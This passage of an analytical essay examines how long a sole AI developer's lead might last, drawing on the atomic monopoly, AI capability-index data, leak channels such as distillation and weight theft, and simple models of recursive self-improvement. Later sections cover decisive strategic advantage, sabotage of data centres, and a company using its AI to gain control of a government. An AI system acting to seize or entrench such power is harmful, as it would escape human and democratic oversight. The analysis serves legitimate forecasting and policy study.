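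The number of people who use AI is also a poor measure of how much they use it. In August 2024 about 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it was involved in at most 3.5 per cent of working hours. Amodei partly accepts that adoption is slow. Fortune (2026) reports that in January he expected AI to be as capable as people at everything within two years, but to displace only half of entry-level knowledge workers within five, because it would take a while to spread.

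None of these surveys covers a superhuman system, which would be worth much more trouble to adopt. But slow adoption affects a monopoly as well as patients. If a developer has no competitors for nine months and most hospitals take five years to adopt its system, the monopoly will end before many hospitals depend on the system.

### What a superhuman system could shorten

Amodei has a good reply about drug trials. He argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work, and researchers need a huge number of patients to detect a small benefit. A rough rule for the number needed in each half of a trial is

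16*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*<sup>2</sup>,

where *p* is the average death rate across the two halves and *d* is the difference between them. If a drug cuts deaths from 20 per cent to 18, each half needs about 6,200 patients. If it cuts them from 20 per cent to 10, about 200 will do. A superhuman system that designed much better drugs could therefore test them in much smaller trials. Amodei thinks a drug could go from start to finish in about a year. He also hopes that better experiments on cells and animals, or even simulations, would mean fewer failed attempts in people.

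Side effects are harder to rule out. If none of *n* patients suffers a side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. After a trial with 200 patients on the drug, that is 1.5 per cent. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer would accept that risk, but a healthy 40-year-old taking a pill against ageing should not. To rule out a side effect that kills 1 in 10,000, researchers must give the drug to about 30,000 people, however well designed it is. If 5 billion people took the pill, a side effect that rare would kill 500,000 of them. The drugs behind Bostrom's 1,400 years would have to pass this kind of test, and some of the harm might take decades to appear.

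Most of the time spent developing the covid vaccines, Amodei's example of speed, went on testing and manufacturing. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorised it in December. A superhuman designer could have saved at most two days of that. Testing and manufacturing were unusually fast because governments paid for doses in advance, tens of thousands of people volunteered, and the virus spread so quickly that the trials produced results within months. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease takes longer because it has to wait for healthy people to develop symptoms.

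A superhuman system could itself do much of the work of adoption. It could connect to a hospital's old software, check its own advice against past cases, write the regulator's documents and teach each nurse individually. People spent much of the 40-year wait for electricity working out how to reorganise factories, and a superhuman system might do that in an afternoon. But it could not consent to a trial on a patient's behalf, or decide who pays when it makes a mistake. A legislature could give it the right to prescribe, but a lack of intelligence has little to do with why legislatures are slow. Until there are enough capable robots, people will also have to build the drug factories, at about the usual speed.

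A developer could meet many patients' needs without giving anyone else access to its system. These patients only need the drug, so the company could do the research internally, as Isomorphic does, and send its best candidates to trial centres. Doctors would need access to diagnose the patients in front of them, but the developer could limit it to licensed hospitals. Serving independent medical researchers would be harder, because the knowledge that helps them design a treatment can also help somebody design a weapon. Fable 5's classifiers sent most biology questions to an older model for this reason.

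## How long past leads lasted

A hospital may need five years to adopt a new system, so it matters whether a developer's monopoly would last months or years. The United States had the only atomic bombs for a little over four years. In recent years, the company with the best public AI model has usually kept its lead for seven to fifteen weeks.

### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949. American officials had tried hard to predict the Soviet date because their plans for diplomacy and defence depended on it. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the bomb project for the government, told the Secretary of War that any country with good scientists and engineers could catch up in three or four years. Most later forecasts were less accurate, and Gordin collects many of them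 in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| General Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project | September 1945 | In 7 to 10 years |
| Groves again | November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years, if it worked in complete secrecy |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | In about 6 years |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | In about 5 years |
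| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, possibly after 1970 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Of the people in the table, Groves knew the most about the bomb but made the worst forecast. He knew how hard it had been to build the factories, and he thought little of Soviet engineers. He also knew that his organisation controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, a secret most of the physicists didn't know. The managers of a sole developer could overestimate their lead in the same way, because they would know every difficulty they had overcome but little about their rivals.

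Groves also asked industrialists for their estimates. One thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a uranium enrichment plant like the American one, according to War on the Rocks. But a rival doesn't have to repeat every step the leader took, and the first Soviet bomb used plutonium, which didn't require such a plant.

Only the US Air Force correctly predicted the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb, according to Marginal Revolution's *Estimating when the Soviets could produce a nuclear weapon* (2010). It may have been partly lucky. Gordin points out that the Air Force would deliver any American bombs, so an early Soviet bomb made the Air Force more important. The Navy had the opposite interest and predicted a later date.

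Soviet spies inside the American project sent home detailed designs, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the one used at Nagasaki. Historians often estimate that this saved the Soviets one or two years. Without the spies, the monopoly might have lasted five or six years, still far less than the 15 to 20 Groves predicted. Most of his error came from underestimating Soviet effort. Stalin took factories from central and eastern Europe, searched Central Asia for uranium, and put the bomb ahead of the needs of an impoverished population. The Soviets had much of the design information and took four years to build a bomb, though Groves had claimed in 1948 that even complete blueprints, delivered on the day Japan surrendered, would not have given them one within a decade.

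The uranium shortage slowed the Soviet project until prospectors found more. Advanced chips are a similar constraint in AI. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That compares only two data centres, so the national gap could be quite different. But a government that wanted to catch up with a sole developer as badly as Stalin wanted the bomb would probably spend whatever it took to get more chips.

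### Civil use of atomic energy

Time reported that Groves told a Senate committee the United States should keep making bombs "under complete governmental control". The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 transferred the program from the army to a civilian commission but kept it under government control. The commission owned all the country's fissile material, private companies could not own reactors, and most technical information was secret by default.

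The commission did share some benefits. From August 1946 the government's reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, supplied radioactive isotopes to hospitals and laboratories. These users received the reactor's products but not the reactor, just as the mathematicians received 722 manuscripts from OpenAI but not the system that produced them.

Congress allowed private companies to own reactors in 1954, five years after the first Soviet nuclear test. Britain also had the bomb by then, so secrecy protected less. The United States also wanted to compete for customers abroad. The first full-scale American nuclear power station began operating in 1957.

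So a monopoly doesn't necessarily lead to wide use. If the owner values secrecy more than sales, a technology can spread faster once the monopoly ends. However, few companies wanted a reactor in 1947, because nobody had yet built one that generated electricity and coal was cheap. Companies could use a superhuman AI on the first day, so its owner would have to refuse many more people than the commission did.

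### Putting AI models on one scale

Measuring a lead between AI models requires deciding which model is better. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of more than 50 tests. A plain average would not work, because few models have scores on all the tests. Tests that are hard enough for new models are too hard for old ones.

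The index instead estimates how capable each model is and how difficult each test is at the same time. A model of capability *C* should score about

1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

on a test of difficulty *D*, where *a* describes how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. If *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50 per cent. With *a* at 0.1, a model 10 points more capable should score 73 per cent and one 10 points less capable should score 27. A computer finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known results. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

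A single number says little about particular fields. A developer could be far ahead in hacking, say, and only average overall.

### Seven weeks for a model, longer for a company

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, from 14 March 2023 until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on 29 February 2024. Seventeen models, starting with Claude 3 Opus, took the top place between then and June 2026, and the median stay was about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes these as 17 changes of lead.

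That description exaggerates how often one company overtook another, because the new top model often came from the same company as the old one. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98. On Epoch's scores, OpenAI had the top model from September 2024 to June 2026, except for two short periods, totaling about six weeks, when Google led.

Google was close behind OpenAI for part of that time, though. In early June 2025, OpenAI's o3 model was about one point ahead of Google's newest Gemini. By Epoch AI's calculation, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point is less than a month's progress.

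A better measure of a company's lead is how long a competitor took to release a model with an equal score. Epoch's dates and scores give these results for some of OpenAI's best models.

| OpenAI model | Release date | First competitor to match it | Days taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Claude 3 Opus | 352 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 |
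| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 56 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 47 |

In the last row, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro are nearly tied. Fable 5 is 0.3 points lower in Epoch's table, and each score is uncertain by several points. ProPakistani reported that Epoch had Fable 5 one point ahead when it came out. Epoch revises old scores as new results arrive, which can reverse a lead this small. In November it also changed its statistical method to estimate the uncertainty better. By then the two highest-scoring models were Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so at least two companies were still near the top of the index.

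Leads have shrunk less in capability than in time. Models without the step-by-step reasoning training that OpenAI introduced in September 2024 improved by about 6 points a year. At that pace, a one-year lead amounts to 6 points, while at 14 points a year, a 15-week lead amounts to 4. Customers may therefore notice nearly as large a difference as before, but for a much shorter time.

### What release dates hide

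The main weakness of these figures is that they start from public releases. If the leader keeps a finished model to itself for some months before releasing it, and its rival does the same, then

actual lead = gap between releases + leader's delay − rival's delay.

OpenAI had GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it. If Anthropic had Claude 3 Opus for two months before release (an invented figure), OpenAI's actual lead was nearly 16 months, rather than the 12 months between the public releases. If both companies waited equally long, the gap between releases equals the actual lead.

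When a company delays a release, outsiders may not know it was ahead. Anthropic had its first Claude before ChatGPT came out but held it back, and Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that he thought this had "real commercial consequences".

OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, but Epoch dates it from its release in April 2025, which leaves Google in the lead for a time that spring. If the December version was already as good as the released one, OpenAI led without a break for 432 days, which is longer than GPT-4's lead lasted.

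Epoch's table also lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview without a score, so the index can't show whether Anthropic was ahead overall in April 2026, when only selected organisations could use that model. This problem probably got worse in the autumn, when several developers were holding models back. A sole developer that released nothing would not appear in the index, and its monopoly could begin without outsiders knowing.

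### Open-weight and Chinese models

Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. Once people have copies, the developer can't withdraw the model or control what they do with it. If open-weight models reach a given ability, nobody has a monopoly on that ability, and restricting access to the first model that had it achieves little.

Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. Its earlier estimate was three months. Models that run on a home computer's graphics card are further behind, by a year or less in Epoch AI's estimate.

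These averages depend heavily on the test. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier (yaroslavvb, *How far behind is open-source AI?*, 2026). On Epoch's index, the first closed model to reach GLM-5.2's score was Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months earlier. Open-weight models were also about seven months behind on a test of following IKEA furniture assembly in photographs, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Developers can train towards well-known public tests, so less familiar ones may measure the gap more accurately.

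A lag of a few months can also make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. The lag measures how long ago a closed model reached the open model's current score. If a company releases a much better closed model, the lag stays the same but the open model has further to catch up. When Epoch measured a four-month lag, the gap in scores was 8 points, which the frontier usually takes nearly seven months to gain.

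Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. No Chinese model led Epoch's index in those years. In November 2026, Amodei estimated that the gap was rarely more than 6 to 12 months. His view was similar in January 2025, when he compared a new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to American models 7 to 10 months older, according to BGR's *DeepSeek isn't as great as it seems*. Amodei wants the government to restrict chip exports to China, so he isn't a neutral judge of the gap, but his estimates fit Epoch's figures.

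A lead this short leaves little time for caution. In February 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk that if American companies were two years ahead, they could perhaps spend six months of that making their systems safe. The same share of a six-month lead, a quarter, is about six weeks, the minimum length of the training delay he announced in November. But his closest rivals are also American, and six weeks would use up between two fifths and nine tenths of the leads OpenAI has had since late 2024.

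### How a lead leaks

Rivals learn from what the leader publishes. In August 1945 the US government released an official account of how it had made the atomic bomb, and Soviet scientists quickly had it translated. AI companies publish less about their best models than they used to, but methods still spread between leaders and rivals. DeepSeek published a paper on how it trained its R1 model, and BGR expected American companies to adopt some of its ideas.

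Employees take knowledge with them when they leave. Amodei led work on GPT-3 at OpenAI before he left to co-found Anthropic, as Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) recounts. Three years later, Anthropic ended GPT-4's long lead. Former employees remember which experiments failed, so they can help a competitor without copying any documents. Most leading American developers are based in California, where courts generally won't enforce a contract that stops someone from joining a competitor.

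General release exposes a model to distillation, in which a rival opens many accounts, collects answers to a huge number of questions, and trains its own model on them. Anthropic calls this a "distillation attack" and wants the US government to help prevent it, as part of keeping a lead over China. A developer can block suspicious accounts and hide the model's detailed reasoning, which is the most useful part for a copier. But a hospital that sends 100,000 patient records for diagnosis may look much like a rival collecting medical training data. Serving more fieldsexposes more of the system's abilities to copying and makes it harder to tell copiers from customers.

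A company that distills the leader's model has to wait for its release, collect its answers and train a model big enough to learn from them. Distillation can bring the company within months of the leader but can't easily put it in front. That may be one reason Chinese companies have stayed close without leading, though their shortage of chips would also explain it.

Theft of the weights can end a lead much faster, because the thief gets the finished model. Soviet scientists with American bomb designs still needed years to make plutonium, while a thief with a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. Weights can also leak without a hostile government's involvement. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them on the internet. Anthropic delayed its next model partly to guard against theft and wants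 tightly restricted computing clusters to make its model designs harder to steal, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*.

A sole developer that kept its system internal could stop publishing, and rivals would have no outputs to train their own models on. Departing employees or thieves could still take its secrets. A rival already working on the same thing can also catch up without any leak, as OpenAI did when it matched Mythos Preview's hacking skills in about two weeks.

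## Whether a superhuman system would lengthen the lead

Recent leaders have had seven to fifteen weeks before a rival matched them. A developer with a superhuman system could use it for AI research and advance faster than others could copy, as OpenBrain tries to do in *AI 2027*. Whether that would work depends on how much extra speed the system gives the leader, how much leaks, and whether anyone decides to end the monopoly by force or law.

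### Hoarding ideas

Six years before he co-wrote *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one project could gain a lasting lead even if AI progress were gradual. Many people who thought about AI then expected a "soft takeoff", in which progress is continuous and spread over many companies, like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. They concluded that no single project could get far ahead, because it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo put the chance that one project could still gain a decisive strategic advantage at 30 per cent or more.

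In his toy model, each project discovers innovations at its own rate and chooses whether to publish them or keep them secret. Every project can use its own secrets plus everything public. Suppose there are 1,000 public innovations, the leader has 100 secret ones and its nearest rival has 50. The leader works with 1,100 and the rival with 1,050. If research speed is proportional to the number of innovations a project can use, the leader makes discoveries about 5 per cent faster than the rival, so the gap of 50 grows. The rest of the world may discover far more in total, but the leader can use whatever others publish.

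To estimate how big a lead would be enough, Kokotajlo guessed that a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else during the industrial era could have conquered the world, and imagined the Germany of 1939 fighting the whole world of 1910. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of it would take between four months and three years, and the leader would have to keep its secrets for only that long. He thought it could, because spying and leaking depend on people and wouldn't speed up nearly as much as research. Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home, but secrets leak much more from a whole economy than from one company.

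One reader replied that the German army would have run out of fuel, since the industry of 1910 couldn't have supplied it. An AI developer has a similar weakness, because however good its methods are, it still buys its chips and electricity from others.

### Who pays for the secrecy

Paul Christiano's main objection was that a company that sells its technology can spend the income on more research, so one that keeps it to itself falls behind in computing power. Kokotajlo had pointed out that DeepMind went for years without a profit while its parent company covered its losses. But if AI were making the whole economy grow very fast, a backer rich enough to fund the leading project one year might look poor three years later, unless the project had been selling something. Kokotajlo came to accept much of this, and suggested that a government could instead tax the booming economy and spend the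 money on a secret project. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others this way, but doubted that a company could.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that a company can avoid this problem by selling a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. A sole developer would probably do the same, deploying its system widely and earning money from customers while keeping its methods secret. But selling access to an AI model reveals more than running a search engine does, because rivals can distil the model.

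The size of the leader also matters. A reader pointed out that a project spending $1 billion a year in 2019 was about 1/100,000 the size of the world economy and would have had to double 17 times to match it. Anthropic's annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026 is about 1/1,500 of a $100 trillion world economy, which leaves 11 doublings. Kokotajlo answered that income is a poor guide to who can conquer whom, since Cortés took Mexico with a tiny fraction of its wealth and soldiers. But thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic also helped Cortés.

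### The mistake Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo changed his mind because of a different objection. In his 2021 *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that his original argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has 90 ideas its rival lacks. A rival that finds 30 ideas a year needs three years to catch up. If everyone innovates ten times faster, the rival closes the same 90-idea lead in less than four months.

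Kokotajlo compared the leader and its rival to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. If everyone keeps all their research private, the distance between the cars grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. If the leader gets 90 per cent of its new ideas from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one during the twentieth century. But he thought a company that did perhaps 30 per cent of the important research itself when the takeoff began would probably gain a decisive advantage.

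A short lead can still be large if progress is fast enough. Four months at ten times the usual speed would bring 40 months of ordinary progress. When a commenter asked whether power should depend on the number of ideas rather than the number of months, Kokotajlo said that it might. A sole developer's monopoly could therefore become more dangerous even if it lasted fewer months.

### An equation for the lead

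The following illustration uses invented numbers to separate the two kinds of lead. Let *G* be the lead, measured in months of ordinary progress. The leader gains *s* months of progress every month. Its rival gains 1 + *cG*, where 1 is what it achieves alone and *cG* is what it gets by copying. A rival that is further behind has more to copy. The lead changes each month by

*s* − 1 − *cG*,

so it settles where this is zero, at *G* = (*s* − 1)/*c*. By then the rival is also moving at speed *s*, thanks to copying, and will reach the leader's present ability in *G*/*s* months.

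| Leader's speed (*s*) | Copying rate (*c*) | Lead in months of ordinary progress | Lead in calendar months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 40 | 8 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 16 | 3.2 |

A leader that goes from twice to five times the ordinary speed quadruples its lead in progress but adds only a few weeks or months to its lead in time. However fast the leader becomes, its lead in time can never exceed 1/*c*, which is ten months in one case and four in the other. A sole developer that wants a long monopoly should therefore worry more about leaks than about speed.

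So far the leader's extra speed has been constant. With recursive self-improvement it could grow with the lead, because a better system does better research. If *s* = 1 + *aG*, the lead changes each month by

(*a* − *c*)*G*.

The developer's lead grows faster and faster if *a* is greater than *c* and shrinks if *a* is smaller, whatever the size of the head start. For example, if the developer starts three months ahead and *c* is 0.1, its lead doubles about every 14 months when *a* is 0.15 and halves about every 14 months when *a* is 0.05.

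Even in the runaway case, the calendar lead levels off at ln(*a*/*c*)/(*a* − *c*), or about eight months here. The rival then reaches each level of ability about eight months after the leader, while the gap in ability between them grows without limit. A government could wrongly conclude from the steady lead that the race was stable.

Real copying is less smooth than this. Theft of the weights would close the whole gap at once, and strict secrecy could push *c* close to zero for a while.

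### RAND's model of two economies

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks the same question about whole economies, one leading in AI and another following. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and the hardware to run it. The leader has a "decisive economic advantage" when these gaps reinforce one another so that its lead keeps growing and the follower can't restore the balance in time.

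If hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, two equations describe what happens to the quality gap *X* and the deployment gap *Z*, both measured as logarithms:

rate of change of *X* = λ<sub>*x*</sub>*X* + β*Z*

rate of change of *Z* = ρ*X* + λ<sub>*z*</sub>*Z*

A negative λ<sub>*x*</sub> means that the follower catches up in quality through copying and its own research. A positive one means that better AI speeds up AI research enough for the gap to feed itself, so λ<sub>*x*</sub> plays the part of *a* − *c* in the equation above. The term λ<sub>*z*</sub> does the same job for deployment, β measures how much a country's AI improves from being in use, and ρ measures how much better AI increases use. The gaps close only if

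λ<sub>*x*</sub> + λ<sub>*z*</sub> < 0 and λ<sub>*x*</sub>λ<sub>*z*</sub> > βρ.

In one of Sytsma's examples, both λs are −0.25, β is 0.05 and ρ is 0.1. The product of the λs is 0.0625 and the product of β and ρ is 0.005, so the lead dies out. In another, both λs are −0.2, which still means fairly rapid catching up, but β and ρ are both 0.9. The products are now 0.04 and 0.81, and the lead grows even though AI isn't speeding up its own research. Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. It gives a developer another reason to deploy widely, because every hospital or bank that uses the system helps to improve it.

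Scarce hardware slows the feedback loop but can create another, in which the leader earns more, buys more chips, runs more AI, learns from it and so earns more. The shortage then protects the lead of the country that can afford the chips.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each covering 20 years, with parameters chosen at random from wide ranges. The ranges in this table cover versions of the model in which investment responds quickly or slowly.

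| Length of initial head start | Runs in which the lead tends to die out | Runs that reach a 100-fold income gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 39–46% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 45–53% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 46–57% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 58–62% |

A longer head start widened the final gap but barely changed how often the lead died out. Similarly, the starting value of *G* made no difference to whether it ran away. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 per cent had a positive λ<sub>*x*</sub>. Nearly all the others depended on buying hardware, and only two came from the development flywheel alone.

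These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not real-world probabilities. Sytsma drew λ<sub>*x*</sub> uniformly from −0.3 to 0.5, so five eighths of the runs had self-reinforcing AI research by assumption. β and ρ range from 0 to 1 because nobody has good evidence about them, and most pairs in that range are large enough to make the lead grow.

The upper limit of 0.5 is also doubtful. Sytsma gets it by assuming that automated research makes the leader's software improve four times as fast as the follower's, and that an eighth of the extra progress lasts as a broad advantage. But a leader that improves four times as fast adds the same amount to the gap every year, so *s* is constant and the lead is limited if there is any copying. A positive λ<sub>*x*</sub> requires the extra speed to grow as the gap grows, and the calculation doesn't show that it would.

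The report's mechanisms are more useful than its percentages, but they fit a company imperfectly, because an American developer that sells to German factories also raises deployment in Germany. The gaps also take a long time to become extreme. In a blog post also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about 10 years when AI speeds up its own research and 14.5 years when it doesn't, though the fastest runs took three years. Governments would have time to notice, and the model leaves out alliances and most of what governments might do.

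### How fast AI makes AI research

The best outside evidence on how much faster the leader is progressing comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to staff and to data on computing power and unreleased models. On 5 November they reported that the company's scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. After allowing for other doubts about the evidence, METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.

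METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI, but warned that this figure was very uncertain (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). If that's right, AI alone has raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times what it was. The models did this mostly by assisting human researchers, who told METR that work done entirely by AI still contributed less.

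METR's figure of 2 is the wrong value for *s* in the lead equation because it compares Anthropic with its own past, while *s* compares the leader with its rivals. If OpenAI has also doubled its pace, neither company has gained speed relative to the other. A sole developer would get the full benefit only if its rivals had to work with much weaker AI.

The figures allow a crude guess at *a*. Anthropic's pace roughly doubled during a year in which it made about two years of ordinary progress, and AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the increase. Each month of progress therefore added about 0.8/24, or 0.03, to its speed. At that rate a lead would keep growing only if *c* were below 0.03, which means a rival ten months behind would gain less than a third of a month's progress each month by copying. *c* has probably been higher than 0.03, because OpenAI's competitors have caught up with it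 so quickly. But *a* could rise a lot once models can do research without people, and METR saw some signs that this was coming.

METR's estimate may be too high for several reasons. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, on which models tend to improve fastest, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the overall finding but notes that the results from public models alone are also consistent with a single jump at Mythos and no faster progress otherwise. The evidence for continued acceleration comes partly from models that outsiders can't test. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who follows this closely, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

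Anthropic's employees gave a much higher number, saying in informal polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, with good reason. In a randomised trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools in that trial are now very old, but people may not have become better at judging their own speed. Faster individual work also doesn't speed up the whole company in proportion, as with OpenBrain's copies of Agent-3.

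One reason to expect more acceleration is the rapid growth in how much thinking AI systems can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that this total is growing more than 500 times as fast as the human total, while the world's research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. Once the AI total is comparable to the human one, research effort would therefore grow enormously. They expect mathematics and computer science to speed up more than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. AI research is mostly code but also needs large training runs, so it belongs partly to both groups. METR found no serious obstacle to faster progress over the next 12 months, although it had changed its mind about the obstacles several times and wasn't confident.

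Outsiders can't settle this by reading the report, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the cuts in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a roadmap for going faster. Whatever its effect on safety, this is the hoarding that Kokotajlo described, since Anthropic told the public that it had sped up but kept the methods to itself.

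### Sabotage

Rivals that can stop the leader don't have to out-research it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang predicted in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states would sabotage any project that seemed about to give another state control of the world. These states might begin with spying and hidden cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and end by bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and hope that the threat alone would keep every country from trying for a monopoly.

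For this to work, rivals have to know when to attack. Satellites can show them a data centre but not a better training method, and a developer that releases nothing gives them little to judge by. If they wait for proof, the system may already be helping to defend itself, but if they attack on suspicion, they might start a war over an ordinary commercial model.

A single attack might not achieve much either. In the earlier illustration, the leader had *s* at 2, *c* at 0.1 and a settled lead of 10 months. If sabotage stops its progress for three months while the rival carries on, the lead falls to just under 5 months. The leader then regains half the loss in about seven months. To wipe out the lead, the saboteurs would have to halt the developer for seven months, which would probably take repeated attacks on several sites. The victim may also respond by trying harder. After Israel bombed Iraq's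 Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq hid its nuclear programme and gave it far more people and money.

Even so, sabotage could shorten a monopoly considerably if the rival was only a few months behind. A hidden cyberattack is much easier to imagine than an air strike on Tennessee, since states already attack one another's networks and usually deny it.

### War

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the usual reason for racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. People want their country to get there first because they think the winner will have a decisive strategic advantage. But if that is true, the losing country faces domination and has a strong reason to go to war before the race ends, so a stronger case for racing also implies a greater risk of war.

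Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI makes it hard to see who is ahead. States can count missiles, but they may judge a secret model's abilities very differently, and each side might enter a war expecting to win. A state might also fear that its enemy's AI will find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that works, leaving its nuclear weapons unable to protect it.

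Some scholars doubt that a superhuman system would lengthen the lead. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others who think espionage would soon remove any advantage. Rendall and colleagues reply that fear of a rival's advantage could still make leaders quick to attack in a crisis, even if the fear was unjustified. That's a fair point about the danger of war, but it also means a war could begin over a lead that would have disappeared anyway.

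The American atomic monopoly is the closest precedent. Nobody went to war to end it, and the United States didn't attack the Soviet programme to prolong it, though some Americans urged an attack. One case can't show that the next monopoly would end as peacefully, especially if it might be permanent. Rendall and colleagues also say that China doesn't yet seem set on racing to superintelligence, so for now the risk comes more from what the United States and China might come to believe about each other.

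A company that sells its system abroad might frighten foreign governments less than a secret military project would. Those governments would have some idea of what the system could do, and their hospitals and banks would benefit from it. But they would lose that reassurance if the company's home government blocked exports, as the American government briefly did in June 2026.

### Seizure and forced sharing

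The developer's own government could end the developer's control much more easily than a foreign government could. In his exchange with Christiano, Kokotajlo expected a company to be nationalised, taxed or copied before it could take over the world by selling good products. This seems right early in a monopoly, because the government could still use force.

American law restricts the government's power to seize companies. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authorisation from Congress. If Congress did authorise the seizure of an AI company, the government would owe its owners fair compensation, which for a company like Anthropic could exceed a trillion dollars. Researchers could also resign, leaving the government with a system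 it didn't know how to improve.

Kokotajlo later gave a more worrying reason why a government might not act. In 2021 he wrote that he was imagining a company that uses its AI to gain control of the United States government through lobbying and activism, rather than one that fights it. A sole developer with systems in every ministry would have plenty of opportunity to do this. Politicians who depended on it for advice might never hear a convincing argument for nationalising it.

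Seizure would also leave the monopoly in place, with the government holding the only superhuman system. Foreign rivals would have more reason to fear the system than when a company was selling access to it. A law that forced the developer to share its technology would do more to create competition. In 1956 the American telephone monopoly AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license its existing patents, most of them free of charge, to other American companies. These included patents on the transistor. But the government had brought the case in 1949, and a seven-year lawsuit would be little use against a monopoly that lasts for months.

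Forced sharing would also be more dangerous for a superhuman system than for a transistor patent, because the system's weights could help people build weapons. A regulator might instead require the developer to rent competitors access to the system on fair terms. This would spread the benefits and raise *c* by increasing copying, but the developer would still control the system.

### The lead that Anthropic wants

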